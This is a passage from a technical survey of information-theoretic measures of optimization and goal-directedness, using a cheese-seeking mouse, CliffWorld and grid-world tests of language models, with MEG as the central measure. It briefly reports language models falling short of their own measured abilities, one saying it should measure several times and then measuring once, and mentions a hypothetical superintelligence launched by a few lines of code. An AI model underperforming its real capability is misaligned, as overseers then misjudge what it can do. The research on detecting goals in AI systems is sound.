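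This doesn't contradict the Touchette-Lloyd theorem. Wentworth's quantity is the number of outcomes a system can choose between, on a log scale, whereas the theorem is about how predictable the outcome is. To apply the theorem to the same lock, suppose a safe contains a million random bits, and anyone who enters the correct 50-bit password can set them all to zero. Someone who sees the password removes a million bits of entropy using 50 bits of information. But $B$ is also a million, because the baseline includes a world where the password is always the same and a blind policy always enters it. The inequality becomes 1,000,000 ≤ 1,000,000 + 50, which is true but useless.

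As with locks, whenever a small amount of information gives access to a powerful action, $B$ already includes that action's effect. The theorem is most informative about environments like the mouse's, where no single action removes entropy by itself.

### Predictable is not the same as good

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which outcomes have them, so a mouse that goes to the wrong side 80% of the time removes as much entropy as our mouse does.

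If the mouse is also allowed to stay in the middle of the grid, it can make the outcome certain by never moving, since it then never gets the cheese. A mouse that does this removes 1 bit of entropy without looking, more than three times as much as the mouse that usually eats. $B$ therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the mouse that usually eats knows anything about the cheese.

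Touchette and Lloyd consider the ability to limit a system's entropy necessary for controlling it, though not sufficient. But some goals don't require limiting entropy. A good poker player deliberately mixes folding, calling and raising, because opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing, so a more predictable outcome can be worse for the player.

The obvious repair is to replace entropy with expected utility. *Proof Explained* lists this as an open problem, and *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* suggested it as a research project, along with an extension to several time steps. But a direct translation of the theorem is trivial. The expected gain of any policy is an average over pairs of an initial state and an action, so it can't exceed the largest gain of any pair. A blind policy that always takes the action in that pair achieves this gain if the environment always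 starts in the matching state. The baseline is therefore at least as high as the gain of any policy with full information. For the mouse, the baseline would be a mouse that always goes left in a world where the cheese is always on the left.

The trivial version differs from the original because expected utility is an average of the values for the separate cases, while entropy is not. Mixing several predictable cases can produce an unpredictable result, and the controller needs information to prevent this.

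### Bits of optimization shrink along a causal chain

We can also use KL divergence to measure how far a system moves the distribution over outcomes. Wentworth's example is a marble that is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. If we tip the box on its side and shake it, the marble ends up in one of the four slots along the lower side. This reduces the possibilities from 16 to four, which is two bits of optimization.

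Here the KL divergence of the final distribution from the initial one equals the drop in entropy, but only because the initial distribution is uniform. If we move a marble from one known slot to another, the entropy stays at zero while the divergence is infinite.

Wentworth proved that these bits can only decrease as the effects of an action spread. Take a chain of events in which each depends only on the one before. The optimizer controls the first event, and everything after that works the same way with or without the optimizer. Call the default and actual distributions of the $i$th event $r_i$ and $p_i$. Then

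$$D(p_{i+1} \,\|\, r_{i+1}) \;\le\; D(p_i \,\|\, r_i).$$

To prove this, we write the joint divergence for two neighbouring events in two ways. Starting from the earlier event, it equals $D(p_i \,\|\, r_i)$, because the later event depends on the earlier one in the same way under $p$ and $r$. Starting from the later event, it equals $D(p_{i+1} \,\|\, r_{i+1})$ plus a term that can't be negative.

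If a rat steals a quarter of the cheese that our mouse finds, the mouse eats 60% of the time. A mouse that tosses a coin and loses the same share to the rat eats 37.5% of the time. Our mouse's advantage over the coin-tossing mouse is 0.278 bits when we measure finding the cheese, but only 0.149 bits when we measure eating it.

This result is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. It is also one of the two properties that Gour and Tomamichel required of every divergence. A reviewer of Wentworth's post pointed out that a version of the second law of thermodynamics follows from the same argument, because if the default distribution stays uniform, entropy grows as the divergence shrinks.

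Kokotajlo applied the inequality to an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. In an hour, a player can't bring about any outcome that had less than a 1 in $2^{36{,}000{,}000}$ chance of happening by default. But another commenter noted that this assumes the default is a player who presses buttons at random. If the default is a player who presses nothing, then pressing a single button counts as infinitely many bits of optimization, and the limit is uninformative.

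A few bits can also have large consequences. One commenter imagined sending a server a few lines of code that start up a superintelligence, which reshapes the world. Random typing has a small but not astronomically small chance of producing those lines, so sending them takes few bits. Wentworth agreed, but replied that choosing what the superintelligence aims for would take more bits. The inequality therefore limits how precisely an optimizer can pick an outcome, but not how much the world changes.

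### Aiming at a goal distribution

A theorem from Dovetail's 2026 research fellowship combines these ideas. The agent tries to bring the distribution of outcomes $p$ close to a goal distribution $g$ rather than to remove entropy, and its loss is the divergence $D(g \,\|\, p)$. The goal can be certain success or a deliberate mixture like the poker player's.

We compare the agent with a "blurred" version of it, which takes each action as often as the agent does but ignores the state. The blurred version of our mouse tosses a coin. Let $\bar p$ be the distribution of outcomes for the blurred agent. According to the theorem, the agent's loss can be lower than the blurred agent's by at most the mutual information between state and action, plus a correction.

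We can derive an exact form of the correction from the data-processing inequality. The state and action together have one joint distribution for the agent and another for the blurred agent, and the divergence between these is the mutual information. The environment then turns states and actions into outcomes in the same way for both, so $D(p \,\|\, \bar p) \le I(X; A)$. Rearranging the logarithms gives

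$$D(g \,\|\, \bar p) - D(g \,\|\, p) \;\le\; I(X; A) + \sum_y \big(g(y) - p(y)\big) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

The final sum is the correction, which is zero if the agent achieves the goal distribution exactly. In that case, the agent's information is at least the blurred agent's loss. The fellowship's theorem replaces the sum with an upper bound derived partly from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when the divergence between them is small.

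For our mouse, with certain success as the goal, the loss is $\log_2(1/0.8)$ = 0.322 bits. The coin-tossing mouse has a loss of 1 bit, so our mouse has reduced the loss by 0.678 bits using only 0.278 bits of information. The correction makes up the other 0.4 bits, which is more than the information contributes, so we can't drop it. The mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time has a loss of 2.32 bits, so this measure, unlike entropy reduction, distinguishes it from our mouse.

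The fellowship's umbrella example shows where the new theorem does better than the old one. It rains half the time. An agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and it succeeds only if it goes out properly equipped for the weather. Suppose it succeeds 99% of the time.

| | Touchette-Lloyd theorem | Goal-distribution theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Best blind policy | stay at home | go out, umbrella or not |
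| Its result | removes 1 bit of entropy | loss of 1 bit |
| The agent's result | removes 0.919 bits of entropy | loss of 0.014 bits |
| Information guaranteed | none | 0.919 bits, with the exact correction |

Staying at home makes failure certain, so the outcome has zero entropy. Under the old theorem, this is a perfect result, as it was for the mouse that never moved. If the goal is instead certain success, staying at home has an infinite loss and no longer affects the baseline.

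The exact form has its own weakness. The goal cancels out because the two sides differ only by the gap between $I(X;A)$ and $D(p \,\|\, \bar p)$, so anyone who knows $\bar p$ could apply the data-processing inequality directly, without mentioning a goal. The goal becomes useful when we don't know how the agent chooses its actions. No blurred agent can have a lower loss than the best blind policy, so we can use that policy's loss as the baseline. If the agent achieves its goal exactly, this loss is itself a lower bound on the agent's information, and we can calculate it from the environment and the goal alone.

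The best blind loss is also straightforward to calculate, whereas finding $B$ requires a search over every initial distribution. We start with all actions equally likely. In each round, we divide each outcome's probability under a given action by its probability under the current mixture of actions, and average this ratio over the goal distribution. We then multiply each action's probability by its average ratio. As long as each outcome in the goal is possible under at least one action, the loss after $k$ rounds is within $(\ln m)/k$ nats of the minimum, where $m$ is the number of actions. In the umbrella example, the three actions start at 1/3 each, which gives a 1/3 chance of success and a loss of 1.58 bits. One round multiplies the probability of each way of going out by 1.5 and the probability of staying at home by zero, which gives the minimum loss of 1 bit.

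### Information about how the environment works

The information discussed so far is about the current state. To choose well, a system also has to know what its actions do, and *Proof Explained* asks whether a similar theorem could capture this kind of knowledge. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, provide one for agents that act perfectly.

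The environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions. Each pair of a state and an action has a list of probabilities for the next state. An observer knows none of these probabilities and starts with a uniform prior over all possible lists. The agent receives a reward that depends on the state and follows the deterministic policy that collects the most reward. If the observer knows the reward and learns the policy, it gains exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. With nine states and four actions, that is 18 bits.

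The proof counts policies. A deterministic policy chooses one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states, so there are $m^n$ of them.

1. Every policy is best in an equal share of environments. To see this, take any two policies and swap the effects of their actions in each state where they differ. This turns every environment where one is best into an environment where the other is best, without changing the volume of the set.
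2. Ties are negligible. The difference in reward between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, a particularly smooth kind of function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing an environment where one policy earns more.
3. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the environment down to one of $m^n$ equal parts, which provides $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits.

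The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. The agent can maximize its average reward over time, a discounted sum, or the total over a fixed number of steps. If there is only one step, every state must be a possible starting point, because the agent's choice in a state where it can't start would not affect its reward. The prior doesn't have to be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged. An observer who already expects one action to be best in almost every state would learn less.

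The number measures the size of the decision problem. It doesn't depend on the reward, so it can't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal. There are only $m^n$ deterministic policies, so learning one can provide at most $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about anything. By the symmetry in step 1, learning the policy of an agent that collects the *least* possible reward provides just as much information. So does learning the policy of an agent that ignores the reward and always picks the action most likely to keep the environment in its current state.

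The theorem also doesn't cover agents that are nearly optimal, choose at random, remember the past or see only part of the state. For example, it doesn't apply to a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. Harwood and colleagues leave these cases to future work, including the question of whether an agent whose reward is within some distance of the best possible must carry a minimum amount of information.

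They contrast their result with work by the Causal Incentives Working Group, which showed that we can recover an approximate model of the whole environment from an agent that performs well on a wide enough range of goals. We can learn much less from an agent with a single goal, because its policy provides only $\log_2 m$ bits for each state, while specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many.

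## Maximum entropy goal-directedness in causal models

We can treat a goal as a hypothesis and check how well it predicts what an agent does, instead of measuring what the agent changes or knows. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1989) that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. For example, assuming that a mouse wants the cheese helps us predict which way it will turn, but the same assumption about a stone doesn't help us predict what the stone will do.

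MacDermott and colleagues measure a system's goal-directedness as how much better we can predict its behaviour if we assume it pursues some goal than if we guess at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

It is hard to say how an agent with a given goal will behave. If we assume it always takes the best action, a single mistake refutes the hypothesis that it has the goal, and our mouse makes a mistake in one of every five trials. We therefore need a prediction for every level of skill that assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it performs.

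### From a causal diagram to a score

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). In the mouse example, the position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. We can also use the network to predict what would happen if somebody forced a variable to take a certain value, say by carrying the mouse to the left. To do this, we replace that variable's table and keep the others.

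To express the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese, we turn the network into a causal influence diagram by labeling the mouse's move as a decision and adding a utility that depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese. The diagram has no probability table for the decision, because the policy supplies one. The utility needn't correspond to anything in the mouse's brain.

We also need a measure of how random a policy is. Brian Ziebart used causal entropy in his work on inferring goals from behaviour. It is the entropy of each decision given its parents, averaged over the situations the agent meets and summed over all its decisions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action depends only on past states.

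We can now calculate MEG in three steps:

1. For each expected utility that the agent could attain, find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that attain it.
2. Among these maximum entropy policies, find the one that best predicts the agent's actual policy, meaning the one that gives the agent's actions the highest average log-probability.
3. Subtract the average log-probability that a uniform guess gives them.

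In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

where $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from step 1, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ stands for the parents of decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The policies in $\Pi_U$ have maximum entropy because any further regularity, such as a habit of turning left, would be an assumption that the goal doesn't justify.

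For a single decision, these policies have the same exponential form as those of Ortega and Braun's agent, with a uniform default:

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(d, s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta u(d', s)}}.$$

Here $u(d,s)$ is the expected utility of action $d$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, which was $1/T$ in their notation. This parameter is zero for an agent that chooses at random and negative for one that favours the worst actions.

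With utilities of +1 and −1, $\pi_\beta$ goes to the correct side 80% of the time when $\beta = \ln 2$. This is the best prediction for our mouse. It gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500, while a uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is 0.193 nats, or 0.278 bits. A mouse that always goes to the correct side gets 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

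### Only the expected utility counts

The best prediction in the mouse example is the mouse's own policy, but this isn't always the case. Suppose another mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. Like the first mouse, it succeeds 80% of the time on average and scores 0.278 bits.

To see why, take the logarithm of the exponential formula and average it over the agent's behaviour. The result is

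$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln \pi_\beta] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - \mathbb{E}_s[\ln Z_\beta(s)],$$

where $Z_\beta(s)$ is the sum in the denominator. The policy enters only through its expected utility, so two policies with the same expected utility get the same score from every $\beta$, and therefore the same MEG. The best $\beta$ is the one whose policy matches the agent's expected utility, and at this value the average log-probability is minus the entropy of $\pi_\beta$. So MEG is the entropy of the uniform policy minus the entropy of the most random policy that does as well as the agent. The score is thus the least randomness that any agent would have to give up to do equally well, which makes MEG a relative of Garrabrant's least-change measure.

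In the formula, the score for each $\beta$ is a linear function of expected utility, and MEG is the maximum of these functions. MEG is therefore convex in expected utility, with a minimum of zero at the expected utility of the uniform policy. So among policies that do better than random at the same task, MEG never decreases as expected utility increases.

The other properties also follow from the set of maximum entropy policies:

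- **Scale and shift.** Shifting the utilities or multiplying them by any nonzero number leaves the set unchanged, because the most random way to attain a given expected utility is also the most random way to attain its rescaled value. The multiplier can even be negative, which is why fleeing the cheese scores as high as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident.

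- **Bounds.** MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is always in the set and step 3 gives it exactly zero. Log-probabilities are never positive, so MEG can't exceed the sum of $\log |D|$ over all decisions. An agent reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. If the mouse could walk or run to the cheese, or go the wrong way, a mouse that always runs would be optimal but would score only 0.585 of a possible 1.585 bits, because the goal doesn't predict whether it walks or runs.

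- **No influence, no score.** If nothing the agent does affects the utility, all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform one. MEG is then zero. However regularly a mouse behaves, it can't score anything for wanting sunshine.

Methods that infer utilities from behaviour often put the utilities straight into the exponential formula with $\beta = 1$. Doubling the utilities then changes the score, as it does with Wentworth's code. A perfect mouse looks more goal-directed when the utilities are doubled, while our 80% mouse looks less so. Fitting $\beta$ makes the score scale-invariant, because it chooses one member of Wentworth's family of targets for each utility function.

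MEG is also closer to additive than the least-change measure. With total cheese as the utility, two independent trials score 0.556 bits, exactly twice the score of one trial. But if the second piece is worth ten times as much as the first, the same behaviour scores only 0.34 bits, because a mouse with those priorities should take much more care on the second trial and this mouse doesn't.

### Unknown goals and intermediate goals

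We often don't know which goal to test. For example, we might suspect that a content recommender is influencing its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as the class of all functions of some chosen target variables.

If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves only two cases. Our mouse scores 0.278 bits if the utility differs between cheese and no cheese, and zero if it doesn't. A richer target can raise the score. For the mouse that is perfect on the left and gets 60% on the right, a utility that also depends on the cheese's side can value cheese on the left far more, and the score then approaches 0.51 bits.

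Targets can also lie at different distances from the decision. When a rat steals a quarter of the cheese that the mouse finds, our mouse's KL divergence from a random mouse is smaller for eating cheese than for finding it. MEG is 0.278 bits for both targets, because the theft only multiplies the expected utility of each move by 3/4. If the rat steals all the cheese, the mouse can't influence whether it eats any, so MEG for eating cheese drops to zero, while MEG for finding it stays the same.

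In general, suppose some intermediate variables $M$ carry all of the decision's connection to the target $T$, so that once we know $M$, the decision provides no further information about $T$. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_M(D).$$

The proof converts any utility function over $T$ into one over $M$ by giving each value of $M$ the average utility it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the maximum entropy policies are the same. The utility functions over $M$ therefore allow every prediction that those over $T$ allow, and possibly others.

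MacDermott and colleagues call such an $M$ a pseudo-terminal goal, because an agent that wants it only as a means looks just like one that wants it for its own sake. We therefore don't need to observe the distant future to detect a long-term goal. An agent that steers toward some state of the world next week must appear at least as goal-directed toward the state of the world tomorrow, as long as tomorrow's variables include everything through which its actions affect next week.

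That condition is easy to break. Let $M$ be the side of the grid where the mouse ends up. Whether it gets the cheese also depends on where the cheese is. The mouse ends up on each side half the time, so no utility function over sides predicts its moves better than a coin toss, and its MEG is zero. Including the position of the cheese in $M$ brings the MEG back to 0.278 bits.

### Several decisions in a row

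When an agent makes several decisions, the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility depends on how each decision affects the options available later. MacDermott and colleagues find this policy for Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. They use Ziebart's soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision.

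For the last decision, the value $Q$ of an action is its expected utility. For an earlier one, it is the current utility plus the expected "soft value" of the next state, where the soft value of a state $s$ is

$$V_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{d} e^{\beta Q(d, s)}.$$

For large $\beta$, this is close to the value of the best action. For smaller $\beta$, it is also higher when several actions are acceptable. The maximum entropy policy takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$.

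Suppose the cheese is two steps away and the mouse has time for only two steps. Both must be correct. A mouse that takes each step correctly 80% of the time, whatever happened before, succeeds 64% of the time. A success counts 1 and a failure 0. The maximum entropy policy with the same success rate has $e^\beta = 5.33$, and we find it as follows:

- After a wrong first step nothing matters any more, so the second step is a coin toss.
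- After a correct first step, the second is correct with probability 5.33/6.33 = 84%.
- The soft values make the first step correct with probability 6.33/8.33 = 76%.

The first step is less accurate because the method uses the most random behavior that fits the success rate, and after a wrong first step the mouse can do anything. The mouse's MEG is 0.487 bits. Two separate trials would give 0.556 bits, but here continuing toward the cheese adds nothing to MEG once it is too late to reach it.

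We still have to find $\beta$. When we raise it slightly, the average log-probability of the agent's actions changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U],$$

the agent's expected utility minus that of the predicted policy. If the agent does better than predicted, we should assume more rationality, and if it does worse, less. For the mouse with a single decision, we can start at $\beta = 0$, where the predicted expected utility is 0 and the mouse's is 0.6. Adding the full difference at each step takes $\beta$ to 0.6, then 0.663, 0.683 and 0.689, approaching ln 2 = 0.693. The curve has a single peak, so this procedure can't get stuck in the wrong place. For a perfect mouse $\beta$ grows forever, but the score still converges to 1 bit.

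When the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utility function in the same way, raising the utility of states that the agent visits more often than predicted and lowering the utility of those it visits less often. If a neural network represents the utility function, the algorithm may stop at a local maximum below the global one, in which case its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

### CliffWorld

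MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind blows the agent one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. For the version with an unknown goal, they used a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square and averaged the results of several runs.

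In one experiment, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the best one. The scores should be in nats, as in the mouse example:

| Share of random actions, ε | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

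Both scores fall toward zero as the agent acts more randomly, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising. With 10% random actions, the agent's behaviour is still highly regular, and some utility function predicts it well, but the reward it is supposed to be pursuing explains less than a tenth as much. This is probably because a few random steps beside a cliff in an upward wind can lose the agent a lot of reward. MEG for a known reward depends only on how much reward the agent collects, so an agent that collects little gets a low score even if it is pursuing that reward.

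In the other experiment, the agent always acts optimally, but the goal region grows from one square to four:

| Goal squares | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A score of 37.8 nats means the average evidence from one run favours the goal over random behaviour by odds of more than $10^{16}$ to one. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. However, the score rises again slightly from three squares to four. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares fits its behaviour better than the true reward does.

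With one goal square, the search found a utility function that scores 34.3, lower than the 37.8 of the true reward. If the network can represent the true reward, the highest score must be at least 37.8, so the search stopped too early. We can see this on a grid of 40 squares by comparing the two scores. If nobody knows a system's true reward, a low score could mean that the system has no goal or that the search failed.

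### Choices that the measure leaves open

MEG always uses the uniform policy as its default, so it doesn't need an account of what the world would be like without the agent. But the uniform policy depends on which actions are listed. If our mouse could also stay where it is, but never did, a mouse choosing uniformly would find the cheese only a third of the time. Our mouse's score would rise from 0.278 to 0.663 bits without any change in its behaviour.

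The choice of target variables matters even more. A mouse that always goes left scores zero with respect to the cheese, but one bit with respect to the side where it ends up. If the target includes the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. They avoid the problem by leaving the actions out of the target. Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) instead gives complicated goals less weight.

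The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable the agent cares about, which makes the score misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about an agent's goals. Finding no evidence in one set doesn't show that the agent has no goals.

The evidence also depends on where the agent goes. Suppose two mice behave identically except at the entrance to a building, where one turns into a maze with cheese and the other into an empty room. Only the first reaches junctions where it shows its skill, so their scores can differ by any amount. Similarly, a mouse that follows a yellow light looks like a cheese-seeker if the light is always next to the cheese. We would have to move the light to tell the difference. An earlier paper, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2023), bases its method on such interventions, defining agents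 as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. But the method only determines whether something is an agent, and the result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG after interventions, but leave this to future work.

MEG also has practical limits. We can't compute it from recordings of an agent alone, because the algorithm requires the utility that other policies would get, and finding that means running them in the environment or a good simulation of it. Soft value iteration also goes through every state and action. This is feasible on a laptop for CliffWorld, but not on any computer for an environment with many interacting variables. Approximations exist, but they make the lower bound only approximate.

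### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They begin with a grid that has no cheese, where every strategy is equally good at finding cheese. Wandering at random is then indistinguishable from searching for cheese, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

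This would follow if MEG measured whether the agent's behaviour is optimal, but it measures whether the goal predicts the behaviour better than a uniform guess does. A goal that no action affects doesn't help predict behaviour, so every mouse in the empty grid scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard respond in a footnote that zero is also the *highest* possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward cheese. They are equal, but only because none of them provides any evidence of goal-directedness toward cheese. The footnote is right that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese, since a hungry mouse may want cheese very much even in an empty grid.

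They grant that the same result may handle the case of a stone that craves cheese. The stone has only one option, so the upper bound of log 1 makes its score zero. They are less sure about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, because the two directions could count as different states with the same utility. This makes no difference if we specify the utility function, because the proof only needs all policies to have the same expected utility, and here they do. But if the utility function is unknown and the target variables record the mouse's route, a mouse that always goes left scores a full bit. So their complaint that the answer depends on the model holds only when the goal is unknown.

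Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we don't know whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. In the original grid, the same moves are best for all these goals, so they all score 0.278 bits. We could separate some of them by offering a different cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but there are always further distinctions we haven't tested. The zero-influence result doesn't help here, because the mouse can influence all of these outcomes.

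In another example, two mice choose their moves at the same time, each observing what the other does. The arrows between their decisions then form a loop, which a causal Bayesian network doesn't allow. Game theory has tools for such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. We can often remove the loop by giving each observation and each move its own time step. If we also hold one mouse's policy fixed, we can treat that mouse as part of the environment and calculate MEG for the other as usual. But the score then applies only as long as the first mouse doesn't change its policy in response.

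Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system wouldn't settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned, and did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that very different internals can serve the same goal. The test is limited because they used simple networks and raw weights, whereas researchers more often look for goals in a network's activations.

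Their main conclusion is that a goal-directedness score describes the relation between a system and the model we use to observe it. MacDermott and colleagues come close to this when they describe MEG as evidence relative to chosen variables. The disagreement is about how much this dependence on the model matters. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a later paper on human override of AI systems, treats it as an advantage because it makes the candidate goals explicit. The paper adds that a high score shows only that maximizing some function describes the behaviour well, not that the function is the agent's own. On this reading, two observers who agree on the variables, actions and environment must get the same number, which makes the score as objective as most statistical measures.

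### How researchers assess language models instead

Nobody appears to have published a MEG score for a language model. Researchers have used other measures instead, several of which are meant to address weaknesses of MEG.

Tom Everitt, one of MEG's creators, later worked on *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which criticizes MEG and similar measures for ignoring differences in capability. In symbols, its normalised score is

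$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the agent's reward and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is what it would get by making full use of its abilities. If our mouse has a poor sense of smell and can't do better than 80%, it scores 1. If it could get the cheese 90% of the time, it scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. MEG is 0.278 bits either way. The criticism is correct for a known utility function, since MEG then depends only on expected utility and can't distinguish a clumsy mouse from a lazy one.

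To estimate capability, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, and could measure the blocks as often as it liked with an instrument that was off by about 10%. The researchers first recorded each model's errors when measuring a block was its only task, then simulated the tower height that a model with those errors should achieve. In the other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build these towers despite random disturbances, and do all of it without knowing the blocks' heights in advance.

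Most of the eight models fell short of their own abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then moved on after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap. The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. These were models available in spring 2025, so the results are more informative about the method than about current systems. The method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the method underestimates its capability and overestimates its goal-directedness.

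Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, return to grids. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has released, walk to a goal square through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares with varying numbers of walls. They measured how often its moves were optimal, the entropy of its policy, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its policy and the optimal one. To get this divergence, we mix the two policies in equal parts and average their KL divergences from the mixture. Unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. It also stays finite when the agent makes a move that the optimal policy never makes. For four mice, the measures compare as follows:

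| Mouse | Policy entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence from optimal | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| always gets the cheese | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| gets the cheese 80% of the time | 0.722 bits | 0.108 bits | 0.278 bits |
| tosses a coin | 1 bit | 0.311 bits | 0 bits |
| goes the wrong way 80% of the time | 0.722 bits | 0.610 bits | 0.278 bits |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence distinguishes the second mouse from the last, which entropy does not. However, the last mouse counts as worse than a random one under this divergence, whereas under MEG it counts as having a goal of the opposite kind.

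GPT-OSS-20B's moves became less often optimal, more random and further from the optimal policy as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Its accuracy fell from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. Arghal and colleagues also added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. They suspect that the model learned in training that keys are worth collecting in games. A measure that considers only the stated goal treats these moves as noise, but MEG with an unknown utility function could in principle detect an attraction to keys.

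They also trained small networks to decode the model's representation of the grid from its activations. The decoded grids were imprecise, but they usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal in the decoded one, so many apparent mistakes may be sensible moves based on an inaccurate representation. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, wherever it is.

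The method most similar to MEG so far is in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They collected 3,194 decisions by the same model in a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a door, and fitted an exponential policy like MEG's to its actions. Their utility function takes the model's activations as input, much as MacDermott and colleagues had proposed for future work. Unlike soft value iteration, their method compares actions only by the state that immediately follows.

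The fitted utilities predicted 29% of the actions in held-out data when the model had to answer immediately and 45% when it could reason first, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. Assuming that the model has a goal therefore helps little in predicting its immediate answers and moderately in predicting its answers after reasoning. In three cases, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that it blocked the way, so lack of information doesn't explain all of its errors. To compute MEG from these results, Okcu and colleagues would need the log-probabilities of the model's actions under the fitted policy, and would have to fit $\beta$ or the scale of the utilities to multi-step plans.

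## Measures that weight policies and goals by simplicity

MacDermott and colleagues keep contrived goals out of MEG by excluding the agent's own actions from the target. But their uniform default still depends on which actions we list, and Yudkowsky's score for plans has the same weakness. Going toward the cheese scored 2 bits as the best of four equally likely strategies. If we distinguish a thousand ways of always going left, say by gait, then going toward the cheese becomes the best of 1,003 strategies and scores about 10 bits.

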